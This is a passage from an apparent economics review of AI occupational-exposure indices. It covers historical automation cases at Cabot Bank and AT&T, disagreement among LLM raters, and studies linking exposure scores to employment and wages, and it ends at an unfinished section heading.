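In the panel's most pessimistic plausible projection, clerical employment would still grow by 10.5% by 1995, compared with 22.2% for total employment. The panel could not determine whether the technology had made clerical jobs better or worse. Many workers were glad to stop retyping manuscripts, but those with strict production quotas or close monitoring were more likely to report symptoms of stress.

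Secretaries' prospects had also diverged by 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Memo Pads Give Way to Modems* (1994) reported that bosses could write their own letters and that software could schedule a meeting for 50 people. Some secretaries had moved into new and often bigger jobs, while others found fewer openings. A recession had also reduced the number of secretaries, so technology was not the only cause.

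### One bank, one technology, two redesigns

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied "Cabot Bank", their name for a large American bank that introduced the same technology on two floors and redesigned the jobs on each in opposite directions. They held 25 interviews with workers and managers, watched each department at work for about ten hours, and got staffing and wage figures from the bank.

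The downstairs department processed deposits. Until the mid-1990s, a proof machine operator handled each bundle of checks from start to finish. The operator removed staples, turned the checks to face the same way, typed in the amounts, compared the total with the deposit slip and tracked down any errors. In 1994 Cabot introduced check imaging, which photographs each check so that staff can view it on a computer, along with software that reads the amounts. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of the checks.

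Cabot divided the rest of the operator's work among three narrower jobs:

| Task | Who did it in 1998 | Hourly pay | Workers per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove staples and turn checks | Check preparer | $9.51 | 16 |
| Enter clearly written amounts | Software | | |
| Enter amounts the software can't read | Keyer | $10 plus bonus | 15 |
| Balance deposits and find errors | Image balancer | $11.00 | 22 |

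In 1988 the bank needed 67 operators per million checks and paid them $10.03 an hour in 1998 dollars. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same economists, gives the later number as 53, a fall of 21%. Nobody lost their job, because the bank's daily volume rose from 1 million checks to 2.8 million and the department grew to 148 workers. However, Cabot grew mainly by buying other banks, so workers elsewhere had presumably processed many of those checks before.

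The upstairs department handled exceptions, such as overdrafts, requests to stop payment and large checks that needed a signature comparison. Each clerk dealt with only one type. A customer who was short of cash might write several checks and then try to stop them, and a single check could set off all three procedures. Three clerks would each search through a box for the same check. The bank might wrongly charge the customer two fees, and no single clerk could resolve the problem.

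Upstairs, Cabot combined the narrow jobs. Each clerk took responsibility for a block of customer accounts and handled every exception on them. The bank began this reorganization before imaging reached the department, so Autor and colleagues could compare staffing at each stage:

| Arrangement | Workers needed for 65,000 exceptions a day |
|---|---|
| Narrow jobs, paper checks | 650 |
| Broad jobs, paper checks | 530 |
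| Broad jobs, check images | 470 |

Staffing fell by 28%, and reorganization accounted for 120 of the 180 positions cut. Autor and colleagues therefore credit reorganization with two-thirds of the productivity gain and imaging with the other third. These shares might have been different if imaging had come first. Imaging would have kept three clerks from each having to search for the same check, but the bank had already achieved part of that saving by reorganizing. Managers may also have found the reorganization worthwhile only because they knew imaging was coming.

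The economists offer different explanations for the two designs. Downstairs, one operator had done everything, probably because moving paper between workers was slow. Images made hand-offs quick, so the bank could benefit from specialization, as in Demirer and colleagues' model of job boundaries. The department also followed the equipment vendor's template, and rules requiring banks to return paper checks limited its options.

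Images made hand-offs easier upstairs too, but the tasks there depended on one another. A clerk who saw a stop-payment request could anticipate a mistaken overdraft on the same account. The vice president in charge wanted better customer service and "more interesting jobs," and clerks in focus groups favored organizing the work by customer. Some other banks adopted imaging and kept narrow jobs for exceptions, so the technology did not require the broad jobs Cabot chose. Autor and colleagues suspected that broad jobs would be more efficient in the long run, but it was too early to tell.

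Average pay upstairs rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour in 1998 dollars. The journal article's figures may overstate the increase, because the earlier figure leaves out the fifth of workers in higher job classifications and the later one appears to include them. The workforce also changed. Most workers had been women with a high school education, but managers now asked applicants how they had solved past problems, which favored college graduates.

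A rough exposure score would have predicted the fall in staffing better downstairs than upstairs. Downstairs, software took over one of the four tasks in the first table, so an equal-weighted score of 25% would have been close to the 21% fall in staffing. Upstairs, the most obviously exposed work was carrying checks between clerks, which occupied about 30 of the 650 workers, or 5%. Raters who counted only this work would have ranked the upstairs department as less exposed, even though its staffing fell by more. They might also have flagged the time other clerks spent looking for checks, but 120 positions disappeared while the department still used paper.

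### Why AT&T took so long to replace its operators

Almon Strowger invented mechanical telephone switching in 1889. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company records, newspapers and census data to examine why AT&T didn't finish replacing operators until nearly 90 years after the invention.

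For much of the first 30 years, the machines were not good enough. AT&T found no real savings or improvement in service in its early tests. Mechanical switching did not match operators on speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. In 1917 the company began recommending it for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

The other early obstacle was that AT&T had built its business around operators. The operator who answered a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who didn't know the number. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial could send only numbers. AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial so that callers could spell the start of the exchange name.

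AT&T also needed new telephones, new directories and equipment that could connect manual exchanges to automatic ones. Some exchanges needed new buildings. Regulators had to approve changes in rates, and the company had to teach the public to dial. Some customers resented having to dial for themselves.

### The integral task model

Feigenbaum and Gross call a task "integral" if it interacts with all of a firm's other activities. In their model, a firm has several activities, such as billing and customer service, and each one needs its own task plus the integral task. The cost of an activity is:

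g = 1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks automated) − β × (1 if both tasks use the same technology, otherwise 0)

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of having technologies that match. Suppose a firm has four activities and both α and β equal 0.2:

| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity | Investments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only the integral task | 0.9 | 1 |
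| Everything | 0.6 | 5 |

Automating only the integral task saves 0.1 per activity but loses the 0.2 benefit of matching technologies, so the firm would turn down the machine even if it were free. Automating everything cuts costs by a quarter, but the firm has to pay for five changes. In general, automating the integral task alone is never profitable if β is greater than half of α. An exposure score would count the task as exposed as soon as a machine could do it.

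The model treats every supporting change as the automation of another task, but that doesn't really describe printing a new directory or teaching customers to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate β for AT&T. Their model explains how ties between tasks could block automation, but it can't separate the delay caused by those ties from the delay caused by poor machines.

These ties explain less of the delay in the 60 years after 1919, when AT&T already knew how to convert an exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute that delay mainly to the size of local markets. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 2,000 subscribers have about 2 million and 45,000 have just over 1 billion. Manual switching became much harder as cities grew, so automation saved the most in large cities.

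The order of adoption fits this explanation. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly converted, compared with 31% of cities ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of smaller ones. Cities where more young women had jobs did not convert earlier, which suggests that a general shortage of workers was not the main reason. But market size can't explain every decision to automate. Some independent telephone companies adopted Strowger's system long before AT&T, especially in small rural exchanges that had trouble staffing a switchboard around the clock.

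AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have weakened its incentive to cut costs, but Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation encouraged it to invest in equipment because it could use the expense to justify higher rates. State-owned telephone services in Britain and Australia took about as long to convert. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia finished in 1991.

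### Operators and the young women who came after them

Feigenbaum and Gross measured the effect on telephone workers by comparing cities before and after they switched to dial service with cities that had not switched. They focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, 261 of which converted before the 1940 census. Conversion cut the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and the operators who stayed were older on average.

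Telephone companies employed more clerks and mechanics, partly to do work that operators had done. They employed fewer electricians but more electrical engineers. The number of managers rose slightly, even though there were fewer people to manage. An exposure score for operators would not have predicted these changes in other jobs.

An exposure score made in 1900 would have correctly identified telephone operators as an occupation that would lose jobs, but it would not have predicted when. Census figures imply about 140,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920, and there were nearly 190,000 in 1930, although almost a third of AT&T's system had dial service by then. The network was growing fast enough to offset the job losses in cities that had converted to dial. Some of the operators' work also moved to callers, who now dialed for themselves.

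Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed the women affected. Operators already working when their city converted to mechanical switching did worst, and ten years later they were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. The next cohorts of young women had far fewer operator jobs to enter, but their overall employment rate did not fall. Growth in clerical and service jobs, including some new kinds of jobs, made up for the loss.

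An exposure index could therefore have been useful for deciding which workers to help, while greatly exaggerating the threat to young women's employment in general. Feigenbaum and Gross similarly conclude in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that local economies can absorb new workers fairly soon after automation, but that automation can still harm the people whose work it replaces.

### What historical cases can show

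Cabot's two floors had the same employer and the same technology, so technology alone cannot determine how employers combine tasks into jobs. AT&T's history disproves the idea that a firm will automate a task as soon as a machine can do it. These two examples don't show how common such cases are.

Famous cases are also a biased sample, because historians and economists have more to explain when a technology leads to a dramatic reorganization. Suppose 20 of 100 technologies led employers to redesign work. If historians wrote about 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80, two-thirds of the published cases would involve redesign, compared with a fifth of all the technologies.

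Some important technologies required little redesign of existing work. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid seed corn spread quickly wherever it suited local conditions, without dramatic changes in farming. Vaccines and antibiotics greatly improved public health without significantly changing medical practice. But the cases the two economists compare to AT&T, such as bank tellers, shipping containers and the tax agency's switch to computers in the 1960s, all involved wider changes.

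Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who reconstructs an exposure score for Cabot's clerks already knows which tasks the bank automated and can make the score look more or less accurate by including or excluding the search for paper checks. Whether a forecast looks right also depends on the end date. A forecast that telephone operators would lose their jobs looked wrong nationally in 1930 and right by 1978, and forecasts about bank tellers looked wrong until after 2010.

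Estimating how often redesign makes an index wrong requires different evidence. Researchers would have to score many occupations before the outcomes are known, then follow all of them, including those where employers changed the work little.

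## Tests of the indices as measuring instruments

Some critics of exposure indices question their reliability, arguing that the scores are noisy and that another rater or index would give the same occupation a different score. Another criticism concerns validity, because even an accurate score measures the wrong thing once an employer redesigns the work. Researchers can test reliability without waiting for effects on jobs, by having several raters score the same tasks, and can often improve it by averaging the ratings. Averaging does not improve validity if every rater is judging tasks that employers are about to drop.

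### Agreement between raters

Many recent indices use language models as raters because a model can label thousands of tasks quickly and cheaply. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested how much the choice of model matters. They gave Eloundou and colleagues' halving rubric and the same O\*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and compared their ratings with GPT-4's original ones. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. At worst, raters agreed on only 57% of labels.

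Yin's essay *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) gives 14% and 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. But the working paper describes a 3.6-fold spread in mean exposure, which fits the share of tasks rather than occupations. The Northwestern article gives a wider range for high-risk occupations, from 3% to 51%.

The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work, according to Lund and colleagues. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that Claude rated jobs from chief executive to factory-floor supervisor as highly exposed, while Gemini gave them very low scores. GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50% and Claude as 80%.

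Some of these gaps reflect improvements in AI, because the newer models' training data covered AI abilities that GPT-4 had no information about. But Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 came out within a year of each other, so their disagreement over supervisors probably comes from different readings of the question. An AI tool may halve the time it takes to write a work schedule, but a rater's answer about whether it halves the time it takes to supervise someone depends on what the rater thinks supervising includes.

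The choice of model also affected estimates of AI's effect on employment. Across counties, Yin and colleagues found a statistically significant negative effect with one set of ratings and an insignificant positive effect with another. The insignificant estimate is also compatible with no effect, and perhaps with a small loss, so the description in Yin's essay of a reversal from job losses to job gains is too strong.

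Exposure rankings vary less from one rating model to another than exposure levels do. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups, then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own jobs. The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. But the rank correlations between pairs of models were between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order.

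A cutoff can turn a small difference between raters into a large difference in the headline figure. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and four jobs score 0.35, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48, so none is above it. A rater who scores every job 0.1 higher puts three of the four above the cutoff without changing their order.

Averaging several raters makes the ranking more stable still. If r is the reliability of one rater, meaning roughly how far other raters would reproduce its scores, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters is:

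kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Henseke and colleagues' study, a single model had a reliability of 0.75 and the average of nine had a reliability of 0.96, which is also the value the Spearman-Brown formula gives. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, used fourteen models. A single model had a reliability of 0.81 on LLM exposure, and the average of all fourteen had a reliability of at least 0.95 on every scale the study used.

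However, if all the models make the same error, the formula counts it as agreement. Henseke and colleagues treat each rating as the sum of the true exposure, an error common to all the models, a bias specific to the model, and an error specific to that model's rating of that task. Averaging the models' ratings reduces the last two but not the common error.

Yin has also said that the models' rankings barely correlate with one another. This seems to conflict with the British results, but the difference may be due to the rubrics. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric sorts each task into one of three categories, so a slight disagreement near the 50% threshold changes the label. Henseke and colleagues asked for probabilities instead, and set the threshold at 25%. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which measures exposure to reinforcement learning (training an AI system by trial and reward), three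 models rated almost 18,000 tasks with a different rubric. Their occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 and averaged 29, 29 and 33. Much of the noise therefore seems to come from how researchers word the question, which they can fix.

### Agreement between indices

Indices built in different ways agree with each other much less than models that use the same rubric. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared scores from more than a decade of studies and found that one score explained, on average, only 11% of the variation in another. Some pairs were negatively correlated. For example, Michael Webb's score for exposure to software tended to be lower in occupations that used computers more.

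The choice of index can determine whether low-paid or high-paid workers look more exposed. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), an ILO research brief, reports a correlation between exposure and wages of −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's index, 0.42 for Eloundou and colleagues' and 0.54 for the one by Felten, Raj and Seamans. A government that offered retraining to the most exposed workers would mostly reach low-paid workers using the first index and better-paid workers using either of the others.

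Some of this disagreement arises because the indices measure different technologies. Frey and Osborne assessed computerization a decade before ChatGPT, and Webb scored robots, software and AI separately. Eloundou and colleagues found that their own scores were negatively related to Webb's robot scores after accounting for other measures, as one would expect given that language models can't do physical work.

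Indices of recent AI agree better with one another. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored tasks on features that should make them easy or hard to automate in general, such as how much training data exists and how much unwritten knowledge the work requires. Its scores correlated at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, despite a completely different prompt. The scores in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* correlated at 0.79 with the index by Felten and coauthors.

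But two indices can agree because they share a flaw. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the Felten and Eloundou scores largely measure how much thinking a job involves, and little that is specific to AI. The Chinese scores also had a correlation of 0.54 with whether people can do a job from home. A researcher who sees exposed occupations shrink might therefore attribute to AI a decline caused by a change in remote work or a general slump in desk jobs.

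Frank and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of scores would predict unemployment risk better than any single score. They defined that risk as the share of workers in each occupational group, state and month who were receiving unemployment benefits, and calculated it from state unemployment office records from 2010 to 2020. They weighted the scores using LASSO, a regression method that could drop scores that added nothing.

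| Information used | Variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Best single score | 10.7% |
| All scores combined | 29.8% |
| Education, skills, state, year and month | 57.4% |
| The same, plus all scores | 75.5% |

Frank and colleagues take the 18-percentage-point gain as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but acknowledge that other factors may explain some of the gain. The result is weak evidence about generative AI because the data end before ChatGPT's release. In the combined model, the weight on the LLM score was negative, so higher exposure was associated with lower unemployment risk.

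Another problem is that the unemployment records sort workers into only about 22 broad categories, such as construction or management. A dozen scores that hardly change over time can help a regression tell these categories apart. Construction workers may claim benefits more often than managers because their work is seasonal, whatever their exposure to AI. Controlling for skills and education removes some of this difference, but perhaps not all of it.

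### Occupations, workers and hours

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerization, assigning the same risk to everyone in an occupation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, and estimated that only 9% of US jobs were at high risk. Many people in supposedly high-risk occupations also did work that was hard to automate, such as dealing with customers face to face.

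The finer measure also did better in Frank and colleagues' comparison, where it explained 10.7% of the variation in unemployment risk, the most of any single score. Frey and Osborne's score explained 0.1%. Both figures are low, and the two indices differ in other ways, so this modestly supports measuring at the level of the worker.

Tasks also change within an occupation over time. Enghin Atalay and colleagues studied the text of newspaper job advertisements from 1950 to 2000 and found that a substantial part of the shift away from routine work happened within job titles. An index that gave each title a fixed set of tasks would have missed that part. By contrast, Henseke and colleagues found in more recent British data that average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24, almost entirely because more people worked in exposed occupations. But that period is short and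 mostly predates ChatGPT, and the survey asked about broad activities such as analyzing problems. A worker could still rate problem analysis as essential after a redesign had changed every problem they analyzed.

Exposure scores contain some information about which jobs will change. Frank and colleagues tracked the skills that O\*NET lists for about 700 occupations and found that adding the combined scores to a baseline model improved its ability to explain changes in those skills by 61%. The individual scores were less consistent. An index of suitability for machine learning predicted more change, while the index by Felten and coauthors predicted less, although both were based on surveys about what the technology could do.

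Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, weight tasks by how often workers do them instead of counting them equally. They convert O\*NET's survey answers into yearly counts, such as 260 for a daily task and 2,080 for an hourly one, and divide each count by the occupation's total. On average, the three most frequent tasks make up about 31% of an occupation's work. With equal weights, three tasks would make up 16% in an occupation with 19 tasks, the median number.

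Estimates for the whole economy also depend on whether a researcher weights the same ratings by workers or by pay. Tasks that AI could speed up only with added software (E2) account for 42% of labor but about 52% of wages, because better-paid workers do more of them.

O\*NET does not record how long a task takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that every task in an occupation takes equally long. Suppose an employee answers a query every hour and writes a report every day. The report gets 11% of the weight, because the employee does the two tasks 2,340 times a year and 260 of those are reports. If a query takes ten minutes and a report takes an hour, the report accounts for 43% of the time spent on the two tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by adjusting the weights as if non-routine tasks took twice as long as routine ones, and their original weights still explained 86% of the variation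 in the adjusted weights. When non-routine tasks were assumed to take five times as long, the figure fell to 56%.

### What a fixed task list cannot record

Redesign could make the index wrong even if raters agreed, judged every task correctly and knew how long each one took. A fixed task list doesn't show which steps an employer has removed, added or moved to another job.

More frequent updates would help with new and moved steps. Lund and colleagues note that O\*NET has had twelve quarterly updates since 2023, but Frank and colleagues point out that each occupation is updated only about every five years.

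Even an up-to-date task list covers only the work that remains after a redesign. The invoice clerk's job went from 40 hours to 12, of which eight were spent on discrepancies. With the new hours as weights, alpha drops from 0.4 to 0.17 and beta from 0.6 to 0.5. The job would therefore score as less exposed on the updated index than before, even though it had just lost 70% of its hours.

Combining indices doesn't correct a flaw they all share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics built its exposure categories from medians across five sources, and this should make them less sensitive to any one rater. But the bureau acknowledges that all five sources treat an occupation as a bundle of independent parts and ignore bottlenecks and complementarities. The three theoretical sources also assume AI no more capable than what was available in mid-2023.

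The ILO brief similarly criticizes all exposure measures made in advance for assuming that current task descriptions will stay meaningful, whereas the main effect of earlier technologies was often to reconfigure workflows. The measures also leave out relative wages, so they can't show whether automating a task would be profitable, and they ignore the extra demand that lower costs might create. The brief concludes that exposure measures can help assess which jobs might be transformed, but do not predict displacement, productivity gains or reskilling needs. Its introduction, however, recommends the measures for setting priorities in reskilling.

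The brief adds that the indices may mispredict which occupations AI will affect, an error that better ratings would not correct. Highly exposed occupations tend to share skills and career paths with many others. If employers need fewer analysts, the analysts may compete for related jobs, and the people in those jobs may be worse off even if AI can't do their tasks.

### Replies from defenders

Defenders can fairly say that these indices were never offered as forecasts. Frey and Osborne made "no attempt to estimate the number of jobs that will actually be automated," and Frank and colleagues report similar disclaimers in almost all the studies they reviewed. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which calculates exposure for 141 countries, says that exposure does not forecast adoption, wages or net job losses. These disclaimers answer the charge of false prediction,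 but they don't help a government that needs a forecast to decide whom to retrain.

Exposure may also be a good measure of something narrower, which is how much people use AI. Murugan and colleagues find that people in more exposed countries use AI more, in data from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. However, the share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation in the national exposure scores, so this much simpler statistic might predict adoption almost as well.

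Another reply is that researchers can update old scores as AI improves, but if they rerun the 2023 rubric with a newer model, the results will reflect both better AI and a different rater. Henseke and colleagues found that successive models from one company can differ as much as models from rival companies. The newest rater also isn't necessarily the best. The Financial Times notes that GPT-4's ratings, the oldest in Yin and colleagues' comparison, come closest to measured use of AI. Newer ratings might match later use better.

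*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) has raters look up evidence instead of relying on what they already know. Its scores are lower than those of Eloundou and colleagues for data entry keyers and software testers, but similar or higher for market research analysts. Looking up evidence could correct mistaken beliefs about what AI can do, including those that all models share, but it would not add steps missing from the task list.

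### Tests of whole projects

Instead of rating tasks, researchers can give AI a complete project and judge the result. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with projects from real remote work. When it came out, AI agents completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably, according to Lund and colleagues. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that score is useful only as a historical baseline.

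AI can score low on whole projects even when it scores high on individual tasks. Suppose a project has 20 steps, AI does each one correctly 83% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, AI completes the whole project only 2.4% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. As accuracy per step improves, success on whole projects can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

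This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the AI. A worker who fixed its mistakes might save many hours on a project that AI could not finish alone, so a project test can understate AI's value as an assistant. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric can overstate that value, because it counts the time saved on each task even if the worker then waits for someone else to finish the next one.

Project tests suit the study of redesign better in one respect, because they judge the finished work and so let AI skip or reorder the steps a person would take. But the projects come from work that employers and clients already buy from people. A company that gives its managers live sales figures may stop ordering a monthly sales report, and a test of how well AI writes the report would not predict that.

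## Whether exposure scores have predicted employment and wages

Researchers usually test exposure scores against employment records using difference-in-differences. They measure how much employment changed in highly exposed occupations after a technology arrived, then subtract the change in less exposed occupations over the same period. If employment fell by 4% in the exposed group and rose by 6% in the other, the estimate is −10 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. The estimate equals the technology's effect only if employment in both groups would have grown at the same rate without it. Researchers can check whether the groups' growth rates matched before the technology arrived, but they can't observe how the groups would have grown afterwards without it.

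Because the method compares two groups, it can't show whether the total number of jobs rose or fell. This is a bigger problem when firms redesign work, since a redesign can affect both groups. Suppose each group starts with 100 workers:

| What firms do | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Estimate | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 10 exposed jobs | 90 | 100 | −10 points | −10 |
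| Move or retitle 10 exposed workers | 90 | 110 | −20 points | 0 |
| Cut 10 jobs in each group | 90 | 90 | 0 | −20 |

The estimate is largest in the case where nobody loses a job and zero in the case where the most people do. In the retitling case, a firm might rename ten clerks "AI operations coordinators", and statisticians might classify the new title under a less exposed occupation. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, finds that employers now put AI in job titles in sales, legal services, customer support and administration as well as in software. In the last row, a redesign removes work throughout a process. The waterboys on the New Orleans docks would have been in the less exposed group, although their jobs depended on the gangs.

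### Routine tasks and middle-wage jobs

An earlier measure of this kind predicted the effects of computers fairly well. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane, the economists who studied Cabot Bank, argued that computers would replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Researchers then scored occupations by how routine their work was. Many of the highest-scoring occupations were clerical and factory jobs with middling pay. These jobs shrank as a share of employment in the United States and Europe, while better-paid and worse-paid jobs grew. In Europe, medium-skill jobs were still declining in the 2010s.

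The scores predicted wages less well. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, return to the example of accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose wages moved in opposite directions after computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. A routine-task score also stays the same from year to year, so it can't predict when a job will change.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, tried to add the missing measure of when occupations were exposed. They identified breakthrough patents, which differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, and compared the text of each with the routine and non-routine tasks of every occupation. An occupation's exposure therefore rose when inventors patented a breakthrough relevant to its tasks, and the same occupation could be more exposed in one industry than in another.

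Exposure through routine tasks was followed by large falls in workers' earnings and by lower employment and wages in the occupation. Exposure through non-routine tasks was followed by higher employment and wages in the occupation, but the older and highest-paid workers already in those jobs still lost income. Kogan and colleagues attribute these losses to new technology making the workers' skills less useful.

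One of their examples suggests that task descriptions can sometimes help predict a redesign. Jeff Bezos's 1997 patent for one-click buying most closely matched the routine tasks of order clerks, whose wages later fell. One-click buying let customers place orders themselves rather than helping clerks fill in order forms faster. But the patent still had to describe taking an order, so its text resembled the clerks' task list.

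### What happened to the jobs Frey and Osborne rated most at risk

Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a probability of computerization and called anything of at least 70% high risk. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared these ratings with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2019 to 2024. They covered only 70 occupations, chosen because Microsoft researchers had ranked them among the most or least suited to AI, based on conversations with its Copilot assistant. Of these, 36 were high risk. Some had nearly identical ratings and very different outcomes:

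| Occupation | Rated probability | Change in jobs | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% | +22% |
| New accounts clerks | 99% | −12% | +24% |
| Models | 98% | +131% | +124% |
| Switchboard operators | 96% | −47% | +28% |
| Industrial truck operators | 93% | +28% | +26% |

Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, counting each occupation equally regardless of size. Low-risk occupations did better than either group. Without the occupation of model, the high-risk group also lost about 6%. Employment fell in 21 of the 36 high-risk occupations, so the ratings had some value as a warning but were unreliable for any one occupation.

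Wages rose most in the high-risk group, by 26% on average, or 23% excluding people who work as models. Broady and colleagues suggest that less experienced workers may have left shrinking occupations, which would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise. Employers may also have had to pay more to fill hard physical jobs.

How well Microsoft's measure appears to predict employment can depend heavily on the starting year. From 2019 to 2024, employment grew by 4% in the occupations most suited to AI and fell by 1% in the least suited, the opposite of what would be expected if AI were displacing workers. But the pandemic had cut manual jobs more deeply in 2020. Measured from 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, employment grew by about 2% in the most suited occupations and by nearly 6% in the least suited.

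The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) compares exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2023 to 2033, in which accountants and engineers gain jobs and payroll clerks lose them. This comparison cannot replace a test against actual employment and wages, because the exposure scores and the projections are both forecasts and could both be wrong.

### Young workers in American payroll records

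The most discussed study of generative AI, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It reported in November 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed.

The August 2026 revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations. The study covers 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms with continuous records from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' beta score, using GPT-4's ratings. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment in this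 age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The 19% shortfall comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81.

The 16% and 19% figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one comes from a statistical model that removes changes affecting a whole firm, while the later one is a simple comparison of growth rates. The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the simple comparison. A summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), reports that estimates from the firm-level model have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

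The effect was much smaller for workers of all ages combined. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, employment grew by about 10%. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, but the records exclude bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in exposed jobs.

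A beta score is the same for a 23-year-old programmer and a 45-year-old one. The scores identified occupations where young people's prospects worsened, but they gave no basis for expecting older workers in the same jobs to fare so differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge people can learn from books than knowledge they gain from experience. Firms reduced their young workforce by hiring less rather than by dismissing more people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as young workers in the least exposed occupations.

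A shift of about five in every 100 young workers from the two most exposed groups to the others is enough to produce the whole 19% gap. The gap does not mean that 19% of these workers lost jobs, or even that so many jobs disappeared. For every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, a total of 98. If both groups had shrunk by the same 2%, there would have been 56 and 42. But employment grew in every older age group, and a shift between occupations can't explain why young workers' total employment did not grow too.

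Another American study, by Dominski and Lee, found much larger losses across all ages. It used the government's monthly household survey and exposure scores that were updated as AI improved. According to Lund and colleagues, an extra ten points of exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. In the payroll records, growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations was only two points below average, over a longer period. The two studies differ in both scores and samples, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

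### Automating and augmenting use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also replaced the judged exposure scores with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Anthropic labels some conversations "automative," meaning Claude does the task for the user, and others "augmentative," meaning it helps the user do or learn something. The economists calculated how common each type was among the conversations related to each occupation's tasks.

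Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations whose share of automating use was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations, after accounting for augmenting use and total use. For workers over 50, the difference was less than one point. Augmenting use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and a small positive one with that of workers aged 41 and over, at 1.5 to 2.4 points.

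The payroll study's best evidence that AI itself played a part is that young people were hurt most in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. But the automation labels describe conversations with Claude, and employers may not organize work the same way. A programmer who asks Claude to write a function has automated a step, yet the firm may still need as many programmers.

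### Interest rates, education and earlier trends

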